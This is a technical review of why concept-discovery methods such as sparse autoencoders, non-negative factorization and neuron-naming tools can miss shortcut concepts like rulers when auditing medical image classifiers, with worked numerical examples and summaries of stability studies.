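Allowing more factors doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns and gave four types of sparse autoencoder one feature per pattern. Some patterns occurred in about 6% of the samples and others in only a few per million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the patterns and the best recovered 43%. The patterns they found were almost all among the most frequent, so a sparse autoencoder could also miss a rare clinical concept. The test was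 severe, with 3,200 patterns packed into 100 neurons, and a less crowded layer might give better results.

A method can also split a concept among factors that mostly represent other things. Suppose eight factors each contain a trace of the ruler, and each trace adds 0.5 to the score. Together they add 4, but an auditor who inspects only factors with an effect of 1 or more will miss all eight. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models. It covers ten models in which a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. In half of them, the sparse autoencoder had no feature that pointed mainly along this direction and instead rebuilt it from dozens of partly aligned features. Since the largest pattern in a layer can lack its own feature, a fainter one can too.

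A concept that affects the score has to change the activations in any layer that the whole computation passes through, but it doesn't need to have its own pattern there. In an early layer, the network may not yet have combined edges and tick marks into a representation of a ruler. In a late layer, it may have already merged the ruler with other evidence that a mole is benign, leaving one pattern for "benign" and none for rulers.

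A concept can also bypass some layers. ResNets have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so a concept can pass around the convolutions inside the block. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) recorded activations before this addition when comparing layers in *What is Missing?*. An auditor who does the same could miss a concept carried by the skip connection.

### Small in the activations, large in the score

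The most troubling failure is that discovery methods can miss a concept the network relies on, even with ample images, enough factors and the right layer. These methods keep whatever helps to reconstruct the activations, and a concept that contributes very little to the activations can still have a large effect on the score.

Suppose a layer represents 1,000 images using two perpendicular patterns of length 1. The main pattern appears in every image with amplitude 10, and the other, the concept, appears in 50 images with amplitude 0.5. The main pattern's total squared activation is 1,000 × 10² = 100,000, and the concept's is 50 × 0.5² = 12.5, or about 0.0125% of the total. A factorization that keeps the main pattern but leaves out the concept still reproduces more than 99.98% of the squared activation.

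If the classifier gives the concept an output weight of 8, the concept's presence adds 8 × 0.5 = 4 to the logit, the score the classifier converts to a probability. This multiplies the odds by *e*⁴, or about 55. A mole with a 5% predicted probability of melanoma would go to 74%.

A second factor might represent a slight variation in lighting instead of the concept. If that variation had an amplitude of 0.12 in each of the 1,000 images, representing it would lower the squared error by 1,000 × 0.12² = 14.4, more than representing the concept would. The auditor could shrink the main pattern by first subtracting the average activations, but that produces negative numbers, which non-negative factorization doesn't accept.

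The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder makes the concept even easier to miss. For a pattern of length 1 and amplitude *a*, the amount *h* that minimises (*a* − *h*)² + *λh* is *a* − *λ*/2, or zero if that is negative. With *λ* = 1, the main pattern shrinks from 10 to 9.5, and the concept disappears.

There is a mathematical link between reconstruction and prediction, but it applies to averages. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare a classifier's original scores with those it gives when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. They prove that

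score error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error,

where both errors are root mean squares over the chosen images, and *L* is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the activations. In the example, the reconstruction error is √(12.5/1,000) = 0.112. If the concept is the only thing with an output weight, *L* is 8 and the bound is 0.89. The actual score error is √(50 × 4²/1,000), which is also 0.89. So the guarantee holds, and an average error of 0.89 might look tolerable, but it consists of 950 images with no error and 50 that are off by 4.

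In real networks, the score error is usually smaller than the bound allows. When Kůr and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with five discovery methods, the error was only a quarter to a tenth of the bound, partly because most of what the methods failed to rebuild lay in directions that hardly affected the scores. This is decent evidence that the lost part is mostly unimportant, at least for everyday photographs. But it can't rule out that a particular clinical concept lies in the lost part and still affects the scores, which is what a hospital needs to check.

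The percentage of variance explained is even less reassuring when one direction dominates. Delisle and Tan report that, for one language model, sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut this unexplained variance by about a third. An auditor can do the same with an image classifier, but it only helps with patterns that a single larger pattern was hiding.

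Lampinen and colleagues showed that training can produce this mismatch on its own. The easy and hard answers mattered equally to the task, but the easy one accounted for more than half of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one for about 5%. The researchers could flip the hard answer without disturbing the easy one by shifting the activations along the hard answer's direction. This took a smaller shift than flipping the easy answer. Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the network computed both perfectly.

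These results are partly encouraging for audits, because many shortcuts are simple. A ruler or a patch of violet ink is probably easier to detect than an irregular mole border, so a network may learn it early and represent it strongly. But networks don't always represent easier features more strongly. When the researchers trained networks to report the colour, shape and texture of objects, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though colour was easier for both to learn. Audits are most likely to miss concepts that are rare or that involve a subtle combination of image properties, such as the processing style of one scanner.

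### Neurons that respond to absence

Some neurons become more active when a concept is missing. The images that activate such a neuron most never show the concept, so an auditor who names neurons or factors from their top images will name this one after something else.

Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. They show that this requires only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and some other source of positive input. Suppose neuron *m* outputs 1 for a mole and neuron *s* outputs 1 for a coloured sticker. A neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(*m* − *s*) outputs 1 for a mole without a sticker and 0 for a mole with one. The images that activate it most are photographs of moles without stickers. If this neuron raises the melanoma score, adding a sticker to such a photograph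 lowers the score. An auditor who also examined the previous layer might find *s*, but the layer with the absence neuron need not contain any neuron that stickers activate.

Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Its second output learned a positive weight for red and blue pixels and a negative weight for green. The image patches that activated this output most contained only red or blue, and the green pixel appeared only in the patches that activated it least.

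They then tested three standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each neuron or filter near the end of the network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In a ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with one of the patches that activated the filter least. The drop relative to random patches was statistically significant for 2,036 of 2,048 filters. In a vision transformer, it was significant for 615 of 768 neurons. This shows that suppression is very common, but because they chose the patches for their low activations, whatever the patches depicted, it doesn't show that nearly every neuron encodes the absence of something a person could name.

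Suppression also affects predictions. When the researchers pasted eight of these patches around the border of a correctly classified photograph and allowed them only to lower activations, the prediction changed 8.2% of the time, against 3.5% for random patches. Without that restriction, the figures were 84% and 8%, but they include more than suppression because the patches often contain evidence for some other class.

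In ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs, coloured patches often accompany benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this correlation by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. On new images without patches, their network correctly classified 99% of malignant lesions but only 4% of benign ones. It had evidently learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer.

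A standard correction penalises the network during training whenever the patch contributes to the score for "benign". After this correction, the network classified 88% of malignant lesions correctly without a patch but only 17% with one, so the patch still counted as evidence against cancer. Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty for the patch's influence on the "malignant" score, which raised the 17% to 43%. They concluded that this removed the bias, because accuracy on patch-free images matched that of a network trained without patches. But adding a patch still cut accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%, a large effect by any reasonable tolerance margin.

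An auditor can look for absence neurons by inspecting the images with the lowest activations as well as the highest. This works only with the values before ReLU. The clustering method of Saini and Papalexakis uses the values after ReLU, where a strongly suppressed neuron and a merely inactive one both have a value of zero.

### Completeness scores

There is a reasonable reply to much of this. Instead of asking how well the factors rebuild the activations, an auditor can ask how well they recover the predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a completeness score for this purpose:

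completeness = (accuracy using only the found concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original classifier − accuracy of guessing).

To calculate completeness, the researchers measure how strongly each part of an image matches each concept and discard everything else. A small trained network converts these measurements back into a full set of activations, and the rest of the original classifier uses them to make its prediction. If the original classifier is 90% accurate, guessing is 50% accurate, and predictions from the concept measurements are 88% accurate, completeness is (0.88 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.95.

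The completeness score can show that a concept is missing even if that concept carries little variance. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, the output depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, and each is present half the time. Knowing all but one of them predicts the output no better than guessing, so completeness is 0. Their discovery method searches for concepts that make the score high, so it doesn't depend on reconstruction. In a test with 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels, people identified all five from the image patches for each discovered concept, compared with three when the concepts came from ACE.

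A low score therefore shows that something is missing. A high score is harder to interpret because it is an average. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a film-review classifier that was about 90% accurate. The missing 0.03 corresponds to about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, or 150 of the 12,500 test reviews. A concept present in 0.1% of patients could decide all their diagnoses, yet leaving it out would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

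The score also compares predictions with the true labels rather than with the classifier's own output. Suppose rulers change 50 predictions, correcting 25 and making 25 wrong. Leaving rulers out would then not change accuracy, and completeness would be a perfect 1. Kůr and colleagues avoid this by measuring how well the concepts recover the classifier's original scores, but they still average over images.

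A high score also does not mean that the classifier uses only the concepts found. If moles photographed with a ruler also tend to have regular borders, the borders may be enough to recover the prediction even though the classifier used the ruler. The small network can also detect the ruler by combining traces of it from several factors. Completeness would then be high because the factors still carried information about the ruler, in a form that no one inspecting them would notice. Yeh and colleagues warn that a high score with concepts that make no sense to people may mean the network relies on something hard to explain.

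Experiments that alter the factors can't solve this problem either. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that altering a factor can confirm that it affects the output, but researchers usually choose what to alter with the same tools that missed the other factors. A strong change to one factor can also hide the contribution of another, making the first look like the only cause.

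An auditor can learn more by comparing the original and rebuilt scores separately for images that contain the concept. In the worked example, the error averages 0.89 over all 1,000 images but is 4 on each of the 50 that contain the concept. But the auditor must first think of the concept and collect images that show it.

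## Clusters that change from run to run

Even when the audit images show plenty of rulers, a method that can find them may do so only some of the time. Most of these calculations start from random numbers, so applying the same method twice to the same network and photographs can produce two different sets of clusters. If only one set contains a ruler cluster, the auditor's conclusion depends on which run they happened to do.

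### Two exact answers to the same problem

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 outputs 2 for photo 1 and 1 for photo 2, while neuron 2 outputs 1 for photo 1 and 2 for photo 2. The matrix of activations is *A* = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with one inner bracket per neuron. With two factors, the product of neuron patterns *O* and amounts *F* equals *A* exactly if *O* = *I* and *F* = *A*, or if *O* = *A* and *F* = *I*, where *I* = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] is the identity matrix.

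| | *O* = *I* and *F* = *A* | *O* = *A* and *F* = *I* |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in factor 1 | Neuron 1 only | Both, in the ratio 2 to 1 |
| Neurons in factor 2 | Neuron 2 only | Both, in the ratio 1 to 2 |
| Photos containing factor 1 | Both | Photo 1 only |
| Photos containing factor 2 | Both | Photo 2 only |

If only photo 1 shows a ruler, an auditor who gets the second answer sees a factor that occurs only in that photo and may name it "ruler". In the first answer, both factors occur in both photos, so neither stands out. The reconstruction error is zero for both answers, so the auditor can't use it to choose between them.

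The factorization of Saini and Papalexakis also penalises large entries, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of *O* and *F*, the smallest total for any exact answer is 8. Both *O* = [[1.41, 0], [0.71, 1.22]] and *O* = [[1.22, 0.71], [0, 1.41]] reach it, where *F* is *O* with its rows and columns swapped. In the first answer, one factor occurs only in photo 2. In the second, one factor occurs only in photo 1, and the auditor could again take it for the ruler.

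Some factorizations have only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the factors. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls these identifiable. A factorization is identifiable if each factor has a photo that contains only that factor and a neuron that responds only to it. The earlier toy case with the ruler and the band-aid meets this condition, since photo 1 contains only the ruler, photo 3 contains only the band-aid, and each has its own neuron. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that zeros in the matrices rule out other solutions, because mixing the factors into a new pair would make some of those zeros negative.

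But *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most data sets don't meet this condition. Photos of moles probably don't either, because a ruler always lies next to skin, so no whole photo contains the ruler factor alone. Weaker conditions also guarantee a single answer, but they too require enough zeros in both matrices.

### Starting points, numbers of factors and audit images

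A method can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one. As Tunnell, DeBruine and Carrier discuss in *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024), the error has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. The one the computer reaches depends on its starting numbers. When they repeatedly factorized a set of face photos into ten factors, runs with similar total errors could have very different errors at the same pixel of the same face. In an audit, one run might therefore reproduce a ruler well and another badly, even if their total errors were similar.

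The auditor also has to choose the number of factors. Biologists who use factorization to sort tissue samples often make this choice by consensus clustering, which favours numbers that give the same groups from run to run. *Identification of metagenes and their Interactions through Large-scale Analysis* describes the steps. In each run, the researcher puts each sample in the cluster of the factor that contributes most to it, then records a 1 for each pair of samples in the same cluster and a 0 for every other pair. The researcher then averages each pair's values over all the runs. If two samples share a cluster in 9 runs out of 10, their average is 0.9. When nearly all the averages are close to 0 or 1, the clusters are stable. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, a review of the method's use in computational biology, 50 to 200 runs are usually enough.

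Tunnell and colleagues are sceptical of the usual ways of using these averages to choose the number of factors. One rule is to pick the number at which a score for the averaged matrix first begins to drop, but they found that this score behaved erratically at larger numbers of factors. Another score mostly kept rising after an initial drop, so the best number depended on the largest number the researcher tried.

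A more serious weakness for a hospital is that consensus clustering assigns each photo to its largest factor, which in a photo of a mole will usually be skin or the mole itself. A small ruler factor could appear in half the runs and vanish in the others without changing any photo's cluster. Every entry in the consensus matrix could then be exactly 0 or 1, which would indicate perfect stability.

Changing the audit images changes the problem the computer has to solve. In the example with two neurons, suppose the auditor adds a third photo that activates only neuron 1, at a level of 1. The answer with the apparent ruler factor is no longer possible, because rebuilding the new photo would take 2/3 of factor 1 and −1/3 of factor 2, and amounts can't be negative. The answer in which nothing looks like a ruler still works. So whether the auditor sees a ruler factor can depend on a single photo,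 even one that shows no ruler.

### Measuring stability

To compare two runs, a researcher has to decide which patterns correspond, since a method returns them in no particular order. The usual solution is to pair each pattern in one run with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average similarity as high as possible. For two runs with *d* patterns each,

stability = max over all pairings of (1/*d*) Σₖ cos(*oₖ*, *o′ₖ*),

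where *o′ₖ* is the partner of *oₖ* and cos is their cosine similarity. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing.

Suppose one run finds the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Pairing them in the order listed gives cosines of 0 and 0.8, an average of 0.4. The other pairing gives 0.6 and 1, and its higher average, 0.8, is the stability. Many researchers instead report the share of patterns whose partner has a cosine of at least 0.7, which is 50% here.

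Both measures compare the patterns and ignore the amounts. In the table above, each pattern in one exact answer has a cosine of 0.89 with its partner in the other. A researcher would therefore count both factors as shared, although only one of the answers contains a factor that occurs only in the ruler photo. A high score doesn't guarantee that an auditor would interpret the two runs the same way.

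### How many features reappear

Most of the measurements come from sparse autoencoders trained on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They matched features between runs in two ways, by the weights that detect each feature and by the pattern it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two autoencoders trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features.

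Smaller dictionaries change much less from run to run. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained autoencoders of three sizes on a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tested a dictionary of 15 features on a language model, using five random seeds.

| Study | Source of the activations | Features in the dictionary | Share with a match in another run |
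|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | Language model | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text-embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text-embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text-embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Language model (Pythia 160M) | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Language model (Llama 3 8B) | About 131,000 | 30% |

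The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the matching rules differ and Peng and colleagues' largest autoencoder also used more features at a time. But the trend holds within each of the two larger studies.

Peng and colleagues propose an optimistic explanation in which a model's activations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and a larger dictionary recovers more of them, starting with the most common. In support, 72.6% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features, and common features were more likely to have such matches. If image classifiers behave similarly, repeated audits will agree well about common concepts such as skin and hair, and least about rare ones such as an unusual scanner.

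Stability also depends on how many features are active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders with 8,192 features on a small language model and called a feature stable if it had a close match in both of the other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256, most features were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

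Small differences in procedure can greatly change the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used the same layer of the same language model as Lim and colleagues, with a dictionary twice as large. Fewer than 2% of features were shared between runs under a strict matching rule like that of Paulo and Belrose, and fewer than 10% under a looser one. Dictionary size, the matching rule and the length of training may all contribute to the gap between the two studies. A hospital therefore learns little from a vendor who reports only that "60% of features were stable".

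Jedryszek and Crook raised the strict figure to about 35% by penalising large weights. In autoencoders trained directly on images of handwritten digits, a similar penalty raised it from 1.9% to 22.5%. The penalty also eliminated most of the features. In one comparison on the language model, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. This may suit an auditor who wants a reliable list of features, but an auditor checking for the absence of a ruler feature has to consider that the penalty may have eliminated it.

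For image models, the main evidence comes from *Archetypal SAE* by Fel and colleagues. They ran each method four times on DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, using 2,000 patterns. Stability was 0.54 for an autoencoder that keeps only its most active features for each input, and 0.71 for one with the standard sparsity penalty. The two relaxed versions of non-negative factorization, Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, scored 0.93. Altering 5% or 10% of the data, instead of changing only the seed, gave similar results.

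Fel and colleagues take a stability near 0.5 to mean that, to a first approximation, half the concepts return and half are new. Stability is an average, so 0.5 could also mean that every concept has a mediocre match. The first reading is more plausible because Paulo and Belrose found that most features had either a close match or a poor one, though they studied language models.

The older methods' high scores also need careful interpretation. These methods explained 67% and 55% of the variation in the activations, compared with 90% for the less stable autoencoder, so the patterns they reproduced consistently gave a less complete description of the activations. Their patterns also lay mostly along a few directions, which probably makes it easier to find a close match for each one. Some versions of these methods don't use a random starting point. *CPG-PAD* (2026), which looks for concepts in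 a system that detects faked faces, uses Semi-NMF with a fixed starting point and acknowledges that changing the seed adds no variation.

### The dispute over archetypal autoencoders

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders to combine the accuracy of sparse autoencoders with the stability of the older methods. Each pattern in an archetypal autoencoder has to be a weighted average of recorded activations, whereas a pattern in an ordinary autoencoder can point in any direction. To make this practical, the researchers summarised the activations as 32,000 k-means centres and built the patterns from those. A relaxed version allows small departures from the averages. On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.93 and explained 89% of the variation, almost as much as the ordinary autoencoder.

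In *Ablating Archetypes* (June 2026), Brzozowski and Chung argued that this stability comes from the starting point. The patterns of an archetypal autoencoder start as the k-means centres, which are the same in every run, so two runs have identical patterns before training. If the patterns are still similar afterwards, this may only mean that training didn't move them far apart. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish between stability, where two runs end up alike, and stabilization, where runs that start out different become alike. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the patterns.

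To test this, they started an ordinary autoencoder, without the archetypal constraint, from the same k-means patterns. The table shows the average distance (1 minus the stability) between paired patterns from two runs.

| Autoencoder | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

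The shared start alone produced the most similar patterns. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal autoencoders from different random starts on the language model, this time measuring the distance from each pattern to the nearest one in the other run. That distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. It fell to 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders, so the constraint seemed to slow convergence.

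The researchers raise a further problem with the cosine measure. If all the activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, any two patterns near their average will look alike. The k-means centres for DINOv2 had an average cosine of 0.30 with one another, which dropped to about zero once they subtracted the average activation. They also report that the public code for archetypal autoencoders omitted this step, although *Archetypal SAE* describes standardising the data.

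Brzozowski and Chung are right about their central point, that comparing runs that start from identical patterns can't show that the method would find the same patterns from different starts. Their evidence that the constraint is useless for images is weaker, because their vision experiment used a single class of image, rabbits, and they tested archetypal autoencoders with random starts only on the language model, with one set of training options. Settling the matter would require repeating that test on a vision model. A hospital that receives a stability score should ask whether the runs had different starting patterns, since an auditor can always get perfect stability by using the same seed twice.

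### Whether unstable features matter

Unstable features would be less of a concern if they had little effect on the network's output. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in another run. They called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. About 52% of the features were stable and about 10% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share to around 8%, where it levelled off.

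They then deleted features from the reconstructed activations, inserted the result into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next word. Unstable features were active less often, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still worsened the predictions much less than deleting the stable ones.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of the space of activations in each run. For example, suppose a ruler shifts the activations in the direction (1, 0). One run finds that direction, while another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) instead. Adding equal amounts of these two directions gives the ruler's direction, so the second run has lost no information, but neither of its features looks like a ruler. In artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 known patterns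 in a single plane. These reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. They note that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

This is moderately reassuring for an auditor who worries that each new run reveals a different set of important causes, but much less so for one checking a particular concept. The experiment averaged the effects of many features on ordinary text, which could hide a few influential ones. It also compared only the features that reappeared in at most 5% of runs with those that reappeared in at least 95%. Nearly 40% of the features fell in between, and a ruler feature could easily be one of them. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a medical classifier, where a rare shortcut can decide a diagnosis.

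The shared region is more useful because, if a ruler is spread over several unstable patterns, an auditor can vary all of them together and measure the change in the score. This works only if the region includes the ruler's direction.

### Repeating the audit

Suppose a classifier uses rulers and each run of a discovery method has a 0.3 probability of producing a recognisable ruler cluster. If the runs are independent, the probability that five runs all miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Nine runs reduce this to 4%, and 13 runs to 1%. So for a concept like this, finding no ruler cluster in a dozen runs is fairly good evidence that the classifier does not use rulers, but a single run is poor evidence.

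This only works if the auditor keeps every cluster that appears in any run. A ruler cluster with a 0.3 probability of appearing in each run has only a 16% chance of appearing in at least three of five runs, and a 0.2% chance of appearing in all five, so an auditor who keeps only recurring clusters will probably miss it. Recurring clusters are less likely to be accidents of the starting numbers. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable clusters collapsed in an autoencoder trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Filtering for stability therefore makes sense when an auditor wants to claim that a concept is present, but it discards evidence against a claim that the concept is absent.

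Keeping everything means more clusters to inspect. Lim and colleagues offer a partial shortcut, a method for predicting from a single run which features will be stable. It uses six simple statistics, such as how close a feature's pattern is to its nearest neighbours, and ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. An auditor could use it to decide whether more runs are worthwhile. However, the method applies only to features that the run has found, and Lim and colleagues developed it on language models.

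The calculation with 0.3 is also too optimistic if that number is a study's average. An average of 30% could mean that every concept has a 30% chance of appearing in each run. It could also mean that 30% of concepts always appear and the rest never do, in which case five runs miss 70% of them, just as one run does. The real pattern seems to be between these two extremes. When Paulo and Belrose compared two runs on Pythia 160M, 58% of the features in one had no match in the other. If every feature had the same independent chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would still have lacked one after eight more runs. The actual figure was about 35%. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

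Many of the features that appeared in only one run were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in the other run responded to unrelated fragments of words. So an auditor can't assume that the features missing from a run are meaningless.

More runs won't help find a concept that has zero probability of appearing in any of them. This happens when every run omits the concept for the same reason, such as a layer where the ruler has no pattern of its own, or a penalty that always removes weak patterns. Changing the layer, the number of factors, the method and the sample of images between runs is therefore likely to help more than changing only the seed. If none of the audit images contains a ruler, no run will produce a ruler cluster, yet stability across runs may be close to 1.

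## Neurons and clusters without a name

A discovery method outputs lists of numbers, and however often an auditor repeats it, someone still has to work out what each list represents. A feature that responds to rulers helps an auditor only if the auditor can tell that it does.

"Unlabelled" can be confusing because researchers use it for both inputs and features. Saini and Papalexakis run their factorization on unlabelled photographs, meaning that nobody has marked whether they contain a ruler. This avoids slow and expensive annotation. An unlabelled feature is a neuron, cluster or learned feature that nobody has matched to a concept. It leaves a gap in the audit because it could represent the concept the hospital is worried about.

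### How features get their names

The simplest way to name a feature is to show a clinician the images that activate it most. Sun and colleagues did this for the 74 active features of their pathology autoencoder. They picked the ten image patches, from a pool of 20,000, that activated each feature most and asked a pathologist what the patches showed. The pathologist judged that 75% of the features found in one collection of slides, and 86% of those in another, each captured a single pathological property. The pathologist had to look at 740 patches. The largest dictionaries would require tens of thousands, so many researchers automate the naming.

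Network Dissection, the method whose labels changed with the image collection in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, uses images in which people have outlined every object. As Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, it compares the region where a neuron responds with the outline of each concept, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. If a neuron responds strongly to 300 pixels, a ruler covers 200, and the two regions share 150, the score is 150/350, or 0.43. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest score. The method can't name a neuron after a concept that nobody outlined, or one that has no outline, such as a camera's tint.

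CLIP-Dissect replaces the outlines with an image-text model such as CLIP, a pair of networks that convert a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. The auditor supplies a list of phrases. The image-text model measures how well each phrase fits each audit image, and CLIP-Dissect then looks for the phrase that best fits the images on which the neuron is most active. In simplified form, the score for concept *t* is

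score = log *p*(*t* | the neuron's top images) − *λ* log *p*(*t*),

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of the concept across all the audit images and *λ* is usually 1. Suppose "ruler" has a probability of 0.4 in the top images and 0.05 overall. Its score is log 8, or 2.08. "Skin" has a probability of 0.95 in both, so its score is 0. This correctly favours the ruler, but it also means that a property shared by all the audit images, such as the tint of a hospital's only camera, can never win.

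SemanticLens (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*) also uses an image-text model. It takes the 20 or 30 images that activate a neuron most, crops each to the part that matters for the neuron, converts the crops into lists of numbers and averages them to represent the neuron. It then scores each phrase on the auditor's list by calculating the phrase's cosine similarity with this average and subtracting the average's similarity with an empty phrase, which removes whatever any text would have in common with the images. The neuron gets the name of the phrase with the highest score, or no name if that score is below a threshold.

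### What the threshold and the phrase list do

The share of unnamed neurons depends partly on the threshold the auditor chooses. The table gives invented similarities for four neurons. Each alignment score is the neuron's similarity to a concept minus its similarity to the empty phrase.

| Neuron | Closest medical phrase | Closest artifact phrase | Empty phrase | Medical alignment | Artifact alignment |
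|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

With a threshold of zero, only neuron D has no name. Raising the threshold to 0.05 leaves neuron C unnamed too, which increases the unnamed share from 25% to 50%. An auditor could name all four neurons by lowering the threshold to −0.02, but D's name would then fit its images worse than an empty phrase does. Adding phrases to the list can also reduce the number of unnamed neurons, but never increase it, even if none of the new phrases is right. This is because a neuron's highest similarity across 1,000 phrases is at least as high as its highest across the first 100.

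In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to networks that read mammograms. With two radiologists, they compiled 369 phrases about mammography and added 394 everyday words. They counted a concept as learned if its similarity to a neuron was at least the average over all neurons and concepts in the layer. By this rule, a network trained on mammograms had learned 298 of the 763 concepts. Of the 465 it had not learned, 129 concerned mammography, so it had "learned" 58 of the everyday words.

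Under this rule, at least one concept always counts as learned, even in a network with random weights, because the highest similarity in a layer can't be below the average. When Salahuddin and colleagues compared two networks, they used the higher of the two averages for both. A network can therefore count as having learned fewer concepts just because the auditor compared it with a different network.

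After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 54 mammography phrases that the network had apparently not learned. Twenty-four of these describe things seen on ultrasound or MRI, so their absence is reassuring. But six contain "architectural" or "distortion". Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, is clinically important. The researchers suggest that it may be too subtle, or too rare in the training data, for the network to have learned.

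That may be right, but the name could also be missing because of the naming model, which combines a text network with the same image network the researchers were examining. If the text network places the phrase "architectural distortion" far from the images that show it, no neuron will get the name, even if one responds to distortions. The researchers also didn't test whether adding or removing a distortion changes a prediction. So the missing name is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the finding.

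Dreyer and colleagues show more directly that an unnamed neuron can matter. They examined how a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs recognises an ox. Several of the relevant neurons matched no phrase on their list better than they matched an empty phrase. The images that most activated three of these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three are shortcuts, since people plough with oxen, palm trees stand in the background, and some of the photographs carry a watermark. The original list consisted mainly of properties of oxen and typical farm scenes, so it did not include these shortcuts.

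The researchers then added the three concepts to a list of artifacts and generated pictures that contained them but no ox. Pictures with only one of these concepts, or only a cart, rarely scored as high for "ox" as pictures of real oxen (the AUC for telling the two groups apart was above 0.98). For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers more than half the time. An auditor who tests unnamed features one at a time could therefore conclude that each is harmless and miss their combined effect.

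### SemanticLens on a melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues also used SemanticLens to audit a medical classifier. They trained a VGG-16, a deeper version of VGG-11, to separate melanoma from all other lesions in photographs from the ISIC collection. They used an image-text model trained on skin lesions to name the 512 neurons in a layer near the output.

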